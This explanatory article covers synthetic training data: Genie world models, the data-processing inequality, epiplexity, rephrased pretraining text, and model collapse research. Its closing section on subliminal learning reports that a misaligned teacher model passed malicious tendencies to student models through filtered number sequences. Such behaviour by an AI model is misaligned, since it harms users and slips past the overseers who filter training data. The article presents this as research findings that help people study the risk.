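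Errors can build up because each frame depends on earlier frames the model generated. If a parked car has a 99.9% chance of remaining unchanged from one frame to the next, then at 24 frames per second it has only a 24% chance of remaining unchanged for a full minute. Parker-Holder and Fruchter claimed that Genie 3's scenes stay consistent for "a few minutes", but TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds* reports that they stopped being consistent after about one.

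The successor, Genie 4, appeared in October 2026. Users can change the weather or add a character while they move through the scene, and the model generates matching sound. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* puts its limit for a consistent scene at two minutes, twice that of Genie 3. The company's own page, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, lists several weaknesses:

- Objects and visual details can change or drift, especially in long sessions, after several complex edits or when the user moves around.
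- Interactions between several independent agents are difficult to model accurately.
- Real places do not come out with perfect accuracy.
- Writing is often legible only if the user's description included the words.

Most of these would be serious problems for a developer training a driving system, since traffic consists of independent agents and road signs carry text. The page shows many sample worlds but has no measurements of how accurately objects move, and a simulated car can skid convincingly yet stop in half the distance it would need on a real road.

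### The limit on generated data

A developer who trains a generator on some recordings can have it produce any number of new examples. An important theorem limits what these can add. Let W be some fact about the world, X the recorded data and Y anything computed from X, with or without random draws. The data-processing inequality states that

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average. In words, no processing of the data can make it more informative about the world than it already was.

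Suppose a road is icy on half of all nights, so knowing its state takes one bit of information. A sensor that is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits about the road. If a generator reproduces the sensor's reading correctly 90% of the time, its output matches the road on 82% of nights and provides 0.32 bits. A perfect copy of the reading would provide 0.53 bits, and nothing computed from the reading alone can provide more.

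Large amounts of generated data can hide this limit. Suppose a pedestrian stepped into the road on 3 of 100 recorded drives in fog. The true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 6%. A generator fitted to these drives produces a million more, and a pedestrian steps into the road in about 30,000 of them. Anyone who treated the generated drives as real would put the rate at 3%, give or take a few hundredths of a percentage point, even though no more real drives in fog had been recorded.

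The inequality applies only to what is computed from X, so generated data can add to a developer's recordings if something else goes into it. For example, a company with recordings only from Arizona can add snow to them using a video model trained on footage from many countries. If X includes all of that footage too, the inequality still holds, and the snow scenes will be no more informative about winter driving than the footage was.

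Checks from outside the generator can also add information. If a model proposes 1,000 ways of braking on ice and engineers try them on a test track, the results are new measurements, so the examples that pass carry information the model did not have.

Developers can also build in physics that the recordings do not cover. For a car with locked wheels, the stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ the friction between tyre and road and g the acceleration due to gravity. With μ at 0.1, a car on ice needs about 51 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 204 metres from 20. A simulator that contains this equation can generate the faster stop even if every recorded car drove slowly, but an incorrect value for μ will make every generated stopping distance wrong. Pomerleau's shifted road images similarly relied on known geometry.

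### What a limited learner can gain

Mutual information doesn't measure how much work it takes to extract the information. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so by this measure someone who knows the rules has nothing left to learn. But people and computers have limited time, so the results of a long calculation can be new to them. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, a 2026 paper on AI in physics, applies this idea to simulations, arguing that running one turns structure implicit in its equations into a form that a learner with limited time can use.

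Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of what such a learner can gain. Consider all programs P that assign probabilities to the data X and run within a time limit T. Choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure a learner can extract in the time available. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that learner.

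A pseudorandom generator shows why the time limit matters. It can stretch a secret 256-bit key into a million bits that no feasible calculation can distinguish from coin tosses. By the usual measure, the output contains at most 256 bits of information, but to a learner with limited computing time it looks like about a million bits of noise with almost no structure.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea with cellular automata, in which a row of black and white cells changes step by step. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours, and there are 256 possible rules. The researchers ran three of them for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

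| Rule | What happened in training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The loss soon reached its minimum | low | low |
| 30 | The loss did not fall | low | high |
| 54 | The loss kept falling slowly | high | medium |

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's colour, so after 48 steps the original pattern has only moved sideways. Rule 30 scrambles the row so much that the models could not predict the result. Rule 54 produces complicated patterns with regularities that a model can discover. All three programs are about equally short and use the same amount of computation, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn.

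Finzi and colleagues advise developers of synthetic data to avoid easily reversed transformations such as rule 15. Their results show that this is not enough, because rule 30 yielded only noise even though it is thought to be very hard to reverse.

Even the order of the data can affect its epiplexity. The researchers trained models on chess games written with the moves before the final position, and on the same games with the final position first. The second version was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity, probably because a model has to learn more about the board to infer the moves from the final position.

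Nobody can search all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity from training runs. The simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 2 over a million tokens, the estimate is 1.5 million bits. This method typically gives estimates several times larger than a more rigorous one does, but the two mostly rank datasets in a similar order.

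Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee that what a model learns will help with a particular task. A model can learn a great deal from rule 54 without learning anything about roads. The same problem arises when developers use epiplexity to steer a generator. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), a second model trains on each batch the generator produces. The more this training lowers the second model's loss on a store of generated examples, the higher the generator's reward. This reward favours data that is neither trivial nor pure noise, but it does not depend on whether the examples resemble anything in the world.

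## Generated text as training material for language models

Developers of language models generate training text partly because the supply of human writing is limited. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated that supply for the research institute Epoch AI in *Will we run out of data?*. They began with Google's web index, which they estimated at about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, those pages contain about 440 trillion tokens. Their median estimate is higher, at 510 trillion, because they combined a range of values for each quantity. Their 95% range is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

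Villalobos and colleagues assume that only 10–40% of web text is good enough to train on, but that training on the same text several times can be worth three to five times as much as a single pass. The two adjustments roughly cancel out and leave about 400 trillion tokens. In 2024 the largest training sets had 10–15 trillion tokens and were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, a set of 10 trillion tokens reaches 400 trillion in a little over four years. The full projection in the paper's 2024 revision is that a single training run will use the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

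Growth has stayed near that trend. *It's All Training* (2026) puts the training set of Qwen3, a 2025 model, at about 36 trillion tokens, which is still less than a tenth of the stock. Paying people to write more would not help much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

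Generated text can also supply kinds of writing that are rare on the web. People mostly use language models in conversation, but *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from the data company DatologyAI, estimates that less than 2.7% of web text is conversational.

### From one web page to training text

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) shows a real page and the text a generator produced from it. The page advertises an intercooler, a part that cools the compressed air entering the engine of a turbocharged Porsche. According to the page, the part has 100% more cooling area than the original and 35% more than any other replacement. The page also describes how cooler air reduces the risk of detonation (fuel exploding at the wrong moment) and allows higher pressure and more power. Repeated headings and a list of model years surround this text.

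Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced rephrasing, in which a fairly small model is told to rewrite a web page, in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024). When Kang and colleagues asked for a full Wikipedia-style article based on an advertisement for a car part, the generator produced three tidy paragraphs and added that the part was "an ideal choice" for improving a Porsche's performance.

The generator also rewrote the same page as questions and answers, but made mistakes. It wrote a question about how large the original part's cooling area was and answered that it was 100% larger than the original part's. It also treated the verb in "bolts in stock location" as a noun and wrote a question about where the bolts should go. A model trained on this text learns the errors too.

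*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a rephraser to stay closer to its source. The reward is three times the improvement in quality, as scored by another model, plus one point each for keeping the meaning, preserving the structure and adding no more than 25% to the length. If the intercooler page scores 3 for quality, a faithful rewrite that scores 5 earns 3 × 2 + 3 = 9 points. A polished but largely invented article with the same quality score earns only the 6 points for quality.

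**Textbook-style writing.** Microsoft's Phi models made this approach well known. In the version Kang and colleagues used, the generator reads a web page and writes an outline for a ten-chapter textbook, aimed at readers such as schoolchildren or experts. It then writes each chapter from the outline alone, often with exercises and answers. A textbook based on the intercooler page might have chapters on turbochargers, heat transfer and engine damage. Almost everything in them would have to come from the generator's parameters, because the page contains so little information.

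Nobody checks the outline against the source. Kang and colleagues reproduce an outline for a book about the Baltimore Orioles' spring training, in which the generator listed the Gulf Coast League as one of the team's two main training fields. A chapter based on that outline would repeat the mistake.

**Relating the entities in a document.** Zitong Yang and colleagues designed EntiGraph to teach a pretrained model the contents of a small collection of documents. They had found that a model trained further on simple rephrasings of the documents soon stopped improving. The generator instead lists the people, things and ideas in a document, then writes a new text about how two or three of them are related.

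The intercooler page might yield four entities: the part, the Porsche, detonation and air pressure. These make six pairs and four groups of three, so one short page can lead to ten texts. A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A text about the part and detonation would explain a connection that the advertisement only mentions. But the generator may also make up connections, and *It's All Training* points out that EntiGraph does not prevent the generator from adding claims absent from the source.

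**Worked solutions to generated problems.** The intercooler page contains enough information for an arithmetic problem. If the part has 100% more cooling area than the original and 35% more than its largest rival, how much larger is the rival than the original? The solution is 2 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 1.48, so the rival is about 48% larger. A program can replace the percentages with 80 and 20 and calculate the new answer, 50%. *It's All Training* describes a dataset made by expanding about 3,000 problem templates this way. The calculated answers are right as long as the template is, which is an advantage over asking a model for the answers.

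### How much generated text to mix in

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models to compare human and generated text. The models had between 100 million and 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The human text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without quality filtering. A model with 7 billion parameters generated the rest as Wikipedia-style rephrasings, questions and answers, or textbooks. The main experiments used 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% generated text. About 400 further models tested smaller steps in this share, starting at 0.5%.

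The measure was the loss on human text from 14 other sources, such as books, legal documents and scientific papers, and on a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Generated text | Used alone | Mixed with web text | Best share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia-style rephrasing | No better than web text | Better than web text at 33% and 67% | About 30% |
| Questions and answers | No better than web text | Better than web text at 33% and 67% | About 50% in small runs, 30% in larger ones |
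| Textbooks | Clearly worse than web text | At 33%, better after about 20 billion tokens; at 67%, worse | Often under 5% in small runs, more in larger ones |

When trained on large amounts of data, models given a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast as models given only web text. If a model needed 100 billion tokens of web text to reach some loss, it would need only 10–20 billion tokens of the mixture.

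Training only on textbook-style data raised the loss on many of the test sources, especially in small training runs. Even when this data made up 33% of the training mix, its advantage over web text seemed to shrink as models grew. Kang and colleagues see a resemblance to model collapse, although they trained their models on generated text only once, not over several generations. They found no such damage from rephrased text.

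The speed-up probably overestimates what a large developer would gain. Unfiltered web pages are a weak baseline, and ordinary filtering would remove some of the same rubbish that rephrasing does. Yu and Xiong compared their rephrased text with web text that had already passed a strict filter. The average gain over that text alone, across 22 tests, was 14.5% for a model with 400 million parameters but only 3.7% for one with 2.8 billion. The larger model's gain rose to 4.7% when they trained it for longer.

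The results also depend on the format of the generated text. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens for *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* and found that tables, mathematical problems, lists of frequently asked questions and tutorials worked better than earlier kinds of synthetic text. The choice of human text mixed with the synthetic text made a substantial difference too.

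### Why restating known text helps

A rephrased page cannot contain more information about the world than the original page and the rephraser combined. Training on it can still help, because a model with limited training extracts only part of what a text contains. *BeyondWeb* reports experiments in which billion-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens. Half of the tokens were good-quality web text, and the table shows what the other half was. The scores are averages over 14 tests.

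| Other half of the training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| The same web text again | 45.5% |
| Different web text of similar quality | 46.2% |
| A model's continuations of the web text | 46.2% |
| Summaries of the web text | 46.7% |
| Textbooks and stories by a larger model | 47.1% |
| Rephrasings of the web text | 49.2% |
| DatologyAI's own mixture | 50.4% |

Rephrasing text already in the training set raised the score three points more than adding new web text did. The last row needs independent confirmation because DatologyAI sells data of this kind, but the summaries came from a short, published instruction that anyone can try.

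The gain from summaries suggests that density matters. Without a summary, the model would spend part of its training on the intercooler page learning to predict the same product name several times. Rephrasing also creates new prediction tasks. The page names the part before its effects, whereas an article might begin with detonation and then introduce the part. Training on both orders can help for the same reason that training on reversed statements can help with the reversal curse.

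Format also contributes, but less than one might expect. When DatologyAI added more web text that was already conversational, scores improved a little and then levelled off. Kang and colleagues compared word frequencies in the training and test texts. Unmodified web text matched the test texts most closely, but models trained on mixtures did better, so rephrasing must do more than make the training text resemble the test texts.

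Developers can also recover pages they would otherwise throw away by rephrasing them. Yu and Xiong started with 72 billion tokens of web text, of which their filter accepted a tenth. They rephrased all 72 billion and kept the best 7.2 billion tokens of rephrased text. Almost two-thirds of the texts they kept came from pages the filter had rejected. When they used only rejected pages as sources, they still got 77% of the total gain.

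### What comes from the teacher

A model trained on text written by another model, often called the teacher, may improve simply because the teacher knew more. An experiment in *RePro* helps separate this effect from that of rephrasing. Yu and Xiong trained models with 400 million parameters on equal amounts of filtered web text and generated text. On their scale, guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.

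| Generated half | World knowledge | All 22 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (more web text instead) | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Rephrasings by a 4-billion-parameter model | 20.2 | 19.8 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on rephrasings by GPT-4o | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| The same model, trained with the faithfulness rewards | 21.2 | 21.7 |
| Questions and answers by a 30-billion-parameter model | 23.0 | 20.8 |

The largest generator gave the best results on questions about the world, and Yu and Xiong think much of its advantage came from knowledge stored in its parameters. It was not rewarded for staying close to the source, so it could add this knowledge to the text. The small rephraser did better overall, although it had never trained on a larger model's rephrasings. Imitating GPT-4o improved results on world knowledge but lowered the overall score. These are differences of a point or two between small models, so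 the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain.

Other studies agree that rephrasing does not need a very large model, but they differ on how small it can be. Niklaus and colleagues found no benefit beyond a billion parameters, and *BeyondWeb* reports only marginal gains beyond 3 billion. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, a generator with 8 billion parameters did better than one with 3 billion, while one with 70 billion was no better, and was consistently worse for Wikipedia-style text. Textbook-style writing probably depends more on the generator, since most of the content comes from the generator's parameters. Even there, the generator's knowledge may not be the main benefit, because in the DatologyAI experiments, plain summaries by a model with 8 billion parameters did almost as well as textbooks by a much larger one.

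Even a small teacher may have been trained on far more text than its student. The summaries came from a Llama 3 model, and Meta trained that family on about 15 trillion tokens, 750 times as many as the students received. *BeyondWeb* acknowledges that the continuations may contain facts from the generator's own training. These experiments therefore do not show how much a leading model would gain from text rephrased by a model no better than itself.

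### Training on generated text alone

*It's All Training*, from the company Pleias and several European universities, describes models that train on generated text from start to finish. The dataset, SYNTH, is based on about 58,700 Wikipedia articles. It took two stages to produce:

1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 133 million tokens of examples, including questions, reasoning and answers. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on these, among them a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters.
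2. The smaller models wrote new questions about each section of an article, about 100 per section, and answered them with the section and a related passage in their prompts. Other tasks included arithmetic, translation and creative writing. The result was almost 80 billion tokens.

Randomly varying settings for each question, such as the reader's expertise and the difficulty, kept the generated text from becoming repetitive. One question in five called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, because a model trained without such examples would learn to answer every question confidently. The researchers skipped the separate stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning because the text already contained instructions and reasoning.

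The researchers compared three 600-million-parameter models with the same design, trained for the same number of steps. One trained on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDF documents. The two models trained on human text could not produce valid multiple-choice answers, so the researchers fine-tuned them on about 140,000 conversations and exam questions.

| Training text | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 tests with open answers |
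|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 42.2% | 24.3% |
| Wikipedia | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| Educational PDFs | 25.1% | 13.5% |

Guessing among four options scores 25%, so the two models trained on human text had learned almost nothing that the multiple-choice tests could detect. This makes the SYNTH model's lead of 16 or 17 points over them hard to interpret. Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size trained on more than 200 times as much text, scored 4.7 points higher than the SYNTH model on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points higher on open answers. The SYNTH model's closeness to Qwen3-0.6B after training on so much less text is more impressive than its lead over the other two, although it and Qwen3-0.6B differ in many other ways.

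The comparison of equal training also leaves out the processor time used to generate the data. Training the SYNTH model took 843 hours. The researchers divided the time spent generating the text among four models, which added 1,536 hours to the SYNTH model's total. That total was more than twice that of either of the other models, without counting the computation used by Gemini. Each model's share of the generation time falls as more models use the same data.

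A model trained this way answers questions about its source articles more reliably than questions about other topics. The researchers asked their largest model, which has 13 billion parameters but uses about a billion at a time, about 500 topics from its source articles and 600 other Wikipedia topics. It declined to answer for 20% of the first group and 67% of the second. When it did answer, 82% of its checkable statements were correct for the first group and 62% for the second. A comparable model trained on web text declined to answer for only 7% of the second group, and 81% of its checkable statements were correct, presumably because its training text covered many of those topics.

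These models were trained on "synthetic data alone", but that data still depends on human writing, because people wrote the Wikipedia articles and Gemini and Gemma were trained on human text. The experiment also has no version without Gemini's examples, so it cannot separate the recipe's contribution from Gemini's.

### How much developers use

Textbook-style data has gone from being the main training material to being one of several kinds. Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 2023, was trained mostly on generated textbooks and matched much larger models on tests, but selected web text was added back for later Phi models. According to Kang and colleagues' summary, the Phi-4 report claims that generated data particularly improves reasoning when the training budget is large. It also warns that such data can leave a model with weaker factual knowledge and a greater tendency to make facts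 up.

Rephrasing is now common among large developers. According to *BeyondWeb*, the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 all reported substantial use of rephrasing or meaningful gains from it. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset includes 1.5 trillion tokens that models generated from high-quality web pages, about 19 times as much text as SYNTH. *It's All Training* lists two more models that rely on some form of rephrasing, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 (December 2025) and Arcee's Trinity Large (February 2026). The leading laboratories do not publish their internal synthetic datasets, so outsiders cannot work out what share of a new model's training text came from another model.

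## What is lost and passed on when models learn from model output

Model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy over generations of models trained on model output, can occur even in very simple models.

### Refitting a bell curve to its own samples

A normal distribution, or bell curve, is about the simplest generative model there is. It has two parameters, the mean and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the real data have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a developer repeats three steps:

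1. Draw 100 samples.
2. Fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the samples most probable. These are the samples' own mean and their average squared distance from it.
3. Draw the next 100 samples from the fitted distribution.

Each round lowers the expected variance by 1%. The average squared distance of the samples from the true mean is 1, but step 2 measures distance from the samples' own mean, which lowers the average by the squared gap between the two means. With 100 samples, that squared gap is 1/100 on average. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or 37% of the original.

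Rare values disappear first. The figures in the table are for a mean that has stayed at 0, and distances are in standard deviations (the square root of the variance) of the real data.

| Distance from the mean | Share of real data | Share once variance is 37% | Times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | 32% | 9.8% | 3 |
| More than 2 | 4.6% | 0.095% | 48 |
| More than 3 | 0.27% | 0.00007% | 3,800 |

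The mean also drifts, because each fit keeps the earlier errors and adds its own. After 100 rounds, it is typically about 0.8 standard deviations from where it started.

A few runs that keep a large variance pull the average up to 37%, but the median run ends with only about 13% of the original variance. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 in step 2 keeps the expected variance at 1, but the median run still falls to about 36%. This happens because changes in variance multiply, so a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves 99%. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that even with this correction, the variance eventually shrinks to zero with probability 1.

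Larger samples slow the process. With 10,000 samples per round, the expected variance falls by only 1% over 100 rounds. But even with a large sample, a rare fact can vanish in a single round. Suppose one sentence in a million mentions a certain village, and a developer draws a million sentences from the model. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the village, in which case a new model trained only on those sentences cannot learn that it exists.

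### Nine generations of a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, using a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. They fine-tuned the model on the articles, then gave it each block of 64 tokens and had it write the next 64. This produced a dataset as large as the original, and they fine-tuned the next model on it. They repeated the process up to a ninth generation.

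They measured perplexity, the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. Fine-tuning on the real articles had lowered it from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original articles, performance got only slightly worse.

Later models produced a larger share of passages to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about an eighteenth-century church dating from the late nineteenth century. The fifth-generation model produced a list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

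The models generated text with beam search, which tracks several likely continuations and outputs the most probable one. This favours common wording in every generation, so variety probably fell faster than it would have with random sampling. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the damage was limited in the 2023 version of this experiment, where perplexity rose, fell back and settled at 12.5–50% above the first model's.

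### Adding generated data instead of replacing the real data

In these experiments, generated data replaced all or most of the original data in each generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with keeping all earlier data and adding each new batch in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The table shows a 9-million-parameter model's loss on the original kind of story.

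| Training data for each new model | 1st model | 4th model | 10th model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest generated stories only | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, written at a temperature of 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Latest generated stories only, in ever larger sets | 1.82 | 2.18 | not tested |
| Original stories plus all generated ones | 1.82 | 1.74 | not tested |

Accumulating the data prevented the damage, and larger models showed the same pattern. The third row rules out the size of the training set as the whole explanation. The fourth model trained for about four times as many steps as the first, and its data included the original stories, so the fall from 1.82 to 1.74 doesn't mean that the generated stories contained new information. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote even those "real" stories, so the experiment tests whether models can preserve a fairly uniform collection, not the full variety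 of human writing.

Results were worse for a model that generates images of faces. Its error still rose when generated images accumulated alongside the real ones, though much more slowly than when they replaced them. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but seemed to lose details such as glasses. However, the model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph that contained them.

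For linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of inputs, Gerstgrasser and colleagues calculated the error exactly. Suppose each round produces T examples with d inputs and random noise of variance σ² in the answers. Let C = σ²d/(T − d − 1), the error of the first model. After n rounds, the error is C multiplied by

- n, if each batch replaces the last;
- 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, if each new model trains only on generated data but in ever larger sets;
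- 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n², if all the data accumulate.

After 100 rounds, these factors are 100, 5.2 and 1.63. The last sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data. Its noise therefore moves the fitted weights by only 1/n as much, and the error depends on the square of that movement. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) strengthens such results for regression and normal distributions, proving that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or developers keep the old data.

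The error is bounded, but with generated batches it still rises to 1.63 times C after 100 rounds. If all 100 batches had been real, it would have fallen to roughly a hundredth of C.

### How 1% of synthetic data can halt improvement

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) prove for regression models that if a fixed share of the training data is synthetic, even 1%, the error stops falling at some level above zero, however much data the developer adds. They call this strong model collapse.

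The one-weight steering model shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the correct weight is 1.5, but a generator labels its examples using a weight of 1.7. With unlimited data, of which a share p is synthetic, the best-fitting weight is 1.5 + 0.2p. The squared error in the weight is therefore 0.04p², and more data in the same proportions will not reduce it.

| Synthetic share | Fitted weight | Squared error |
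|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.7 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1.502 | 0.000004 |

With a share of 1%, improvement stops only when the squared error falls to one ten-thousandth of the generator's. A developer would not notice this limit until the weight was accurate to about 0.002. At a share of 50%, the limit could matter a great deal.

The result is compatible with the experiments on accumulated data, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error keeps growing, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether it keeps falling. The proof also requires that the generator's rule stay wrong by a fixed amount as the dataset grows. If the generator improves along with the data, the limit falls too.

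Poor synthetic data generally harmed larger models more in this analysis, because they could fit the generator's errors more closely. The theory predicts that this trend can reverse once a model is large enough to fit all its training examples, though some damage remains.

### Generated data first, real data last

The error limit depends on mixing real and synthetic data throughout training. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) compares this with training on all the synthetic examples first and then all the real ones. With the same fixed share of synthetic data, mixing leaves an error limit proportional to p², as before, but with two-stage training the error goes to zero as the amount of data grows.

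In the mixed order, synthetic examples keep moving the weight towards 1.7 until training ends, whereas in the two-stage order they determine only where the second stage starts. Suppose each real example removes 10% of the remaining gap between the model's weight and the correct weight of 1.5, so 20 examples leave 12% of it. A model trained on the real examples alone, starting at 0, ends up 0.18 away from the correct weight, while one that starts at 1.7 ends up 0.024 away. If the generator's weight had been 3.5, the two-stage model would have ended up 0.24 away, which is worse than training on the real examples alone.

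Li and Zou give an exact condition for when the synthetic stage helps. For a model with one weight, it is

(m − w*)² + v < (w₀ − w*)²

where w* is the correct weight, w₀ is the starting weight, and m and v are the mean and variance of the weight after the synthetic stage. The variance appears because a short or noisy synthetic stage may leave the weight far from m. With many weights, the condition gives more importance to errors that the available real data would correct slowly. Synthetic data therefore help most where real data are scarce.

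This theory assumes that the generator gives wrong answers to realistic questions. It doesn't cover a generator that never produces rare questions, and it has not been extended to large language models.

### What researchers mean by collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight meanings of "model collapse" in 28 papers. Three describe an increase in average error on real data, which can be any increase, a catastrophic one or one without limit. Four describe changes in what the model generates: variety shrinks to almost nothing, whole categories disappear or merge, rare cases disappear, or material appears that has no counterpart in the real data. The eighth is a change in how much additional data improves the model.

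Researchers who define collapse differently can draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues trained image generators on real faces plus a growing number of generated ones. The error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. At the end of 2025, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* reported that the field still had no general definition of collapse.

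For pretraining, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that accumulating data is much more realistic than replacing it, because developers keep their old data and the web still contains older human writing. Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. The researchers therefore expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error. They expect models to lose some rare cases, but cannot say how many or how fast. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so this is not an independent review of them, but the point about old data is hard to dispute.

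The outcome is less certain if human writing becomes a tiny share of the web and developers train on only a sample of the total. In experiments of this kind the loss seems to stabilise, but no theory yet guarantees it. Schaeffer and colleagues also consider total collapse, in which a model can produce only one output. They calculate that if each generation simply copied the frequencies in a sample from the last, with as much text as the web contains, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse begin. Rare facts, however, can vanish in a single generation.

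### Checking outputs before training on them

Developers often select generated data before using it. Yu and Xiong, for example, kept only the best tenth of their rephrased text. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Yunzhen Feng and colleagues studied the effect of selection on transformers that compute properties of matrices and language models that summarise news. Training on unselected output made the models worse, but selecting the output with a verifier, even an imperfect one, could prevent this.

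An imperfect verifier can still improve the training data. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 54 correct and 8 wrong, so 87% of the selected data is correct. If the next model also answers correctly 87% of the time, applying the same check to its answers raises the correct share to 97%. A verifier that accepted correct and wrong answers equally often would leave the share at the original 60%.

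Filtering a model's output cannot restore what the model no longer produces, and it can speed up the loss of variety. If a developer keeps only the half of the bell curve's samples nearest the mean, perhaps because they look most typical, the variance falls to 14% of its previous value in one round. A filter that favours conventional prose may do something similar to text. Even a perfect check for correct answers will not preserve an unusual way of solving a problem if the model has stopped using it.

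### Errors and habits that pass unnoticed

Errors that the verifier misses become part of the next model's training data. If each generation copies its predecessor's mistakes and gets 2% of the remaining correct facts wrong, almost 10% of all the facts will be wrong after five generations.

A model's style can narrow over generations even when its outputs contain no mistakes. Suppose a model begins 60% of its explanations with a definition and 40% with an example, and writes the next model's training data at a temperature of 0.5. This setting squares the odds, so the share of definitions rises to 69%, then to 84% and 96% over two more rounds. Every explanation may still be good, so a reader who checks them one at a time will not see the change. In the TinyStories experiment, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 more than tripled the tenth model's loss when each generation's output replaced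 the earlier training data.

### Traits carried by number sequences

A model can also pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a student model on them. The student had started as a copy of the teacher without the instruction. After training, it named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before.

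Harmful traits can spread in the same way. When the teacher had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, students trained on its number sequences also gave some malicious answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning.

The numbers usually transmitted the trait only when the teacher and student started from the same model. They therefore seem to reflect small changes in the teacher's parameters, and probably contain no hidden message about owls that any model could learn.

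A toy model with two weights, both starting at 1, shows how this can work. Its score for owls is the first weight, and its output on a number task is the sum of both weights.

1. Training on owls raises the teacher's first weight to 1.2, which also raises its output on the number task from 2 to 2.2.
2. A student with the original weights trains only on the number task, with 2.2 as the correct answer.
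3. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, so they end at 1.1. The student's owl score has moved halfway to the teacher's, although it never trained on owls.

A student that started with weights of 0.5 and 2 would have to lower its output from 2.5 to 2.2. Its owl score would fall from 0.5 to 0.35, further from the teacher's.

Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose the teacher and student start as identical models, and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, it moves either partly in the same direction as the teacher's step or, at worst, perpendicular to it. The proof covers training on the teacher's exact outputs with tiny steps, while the experiments used sampled text and many updates, so it explains why the effect is possible but does not predict its size.

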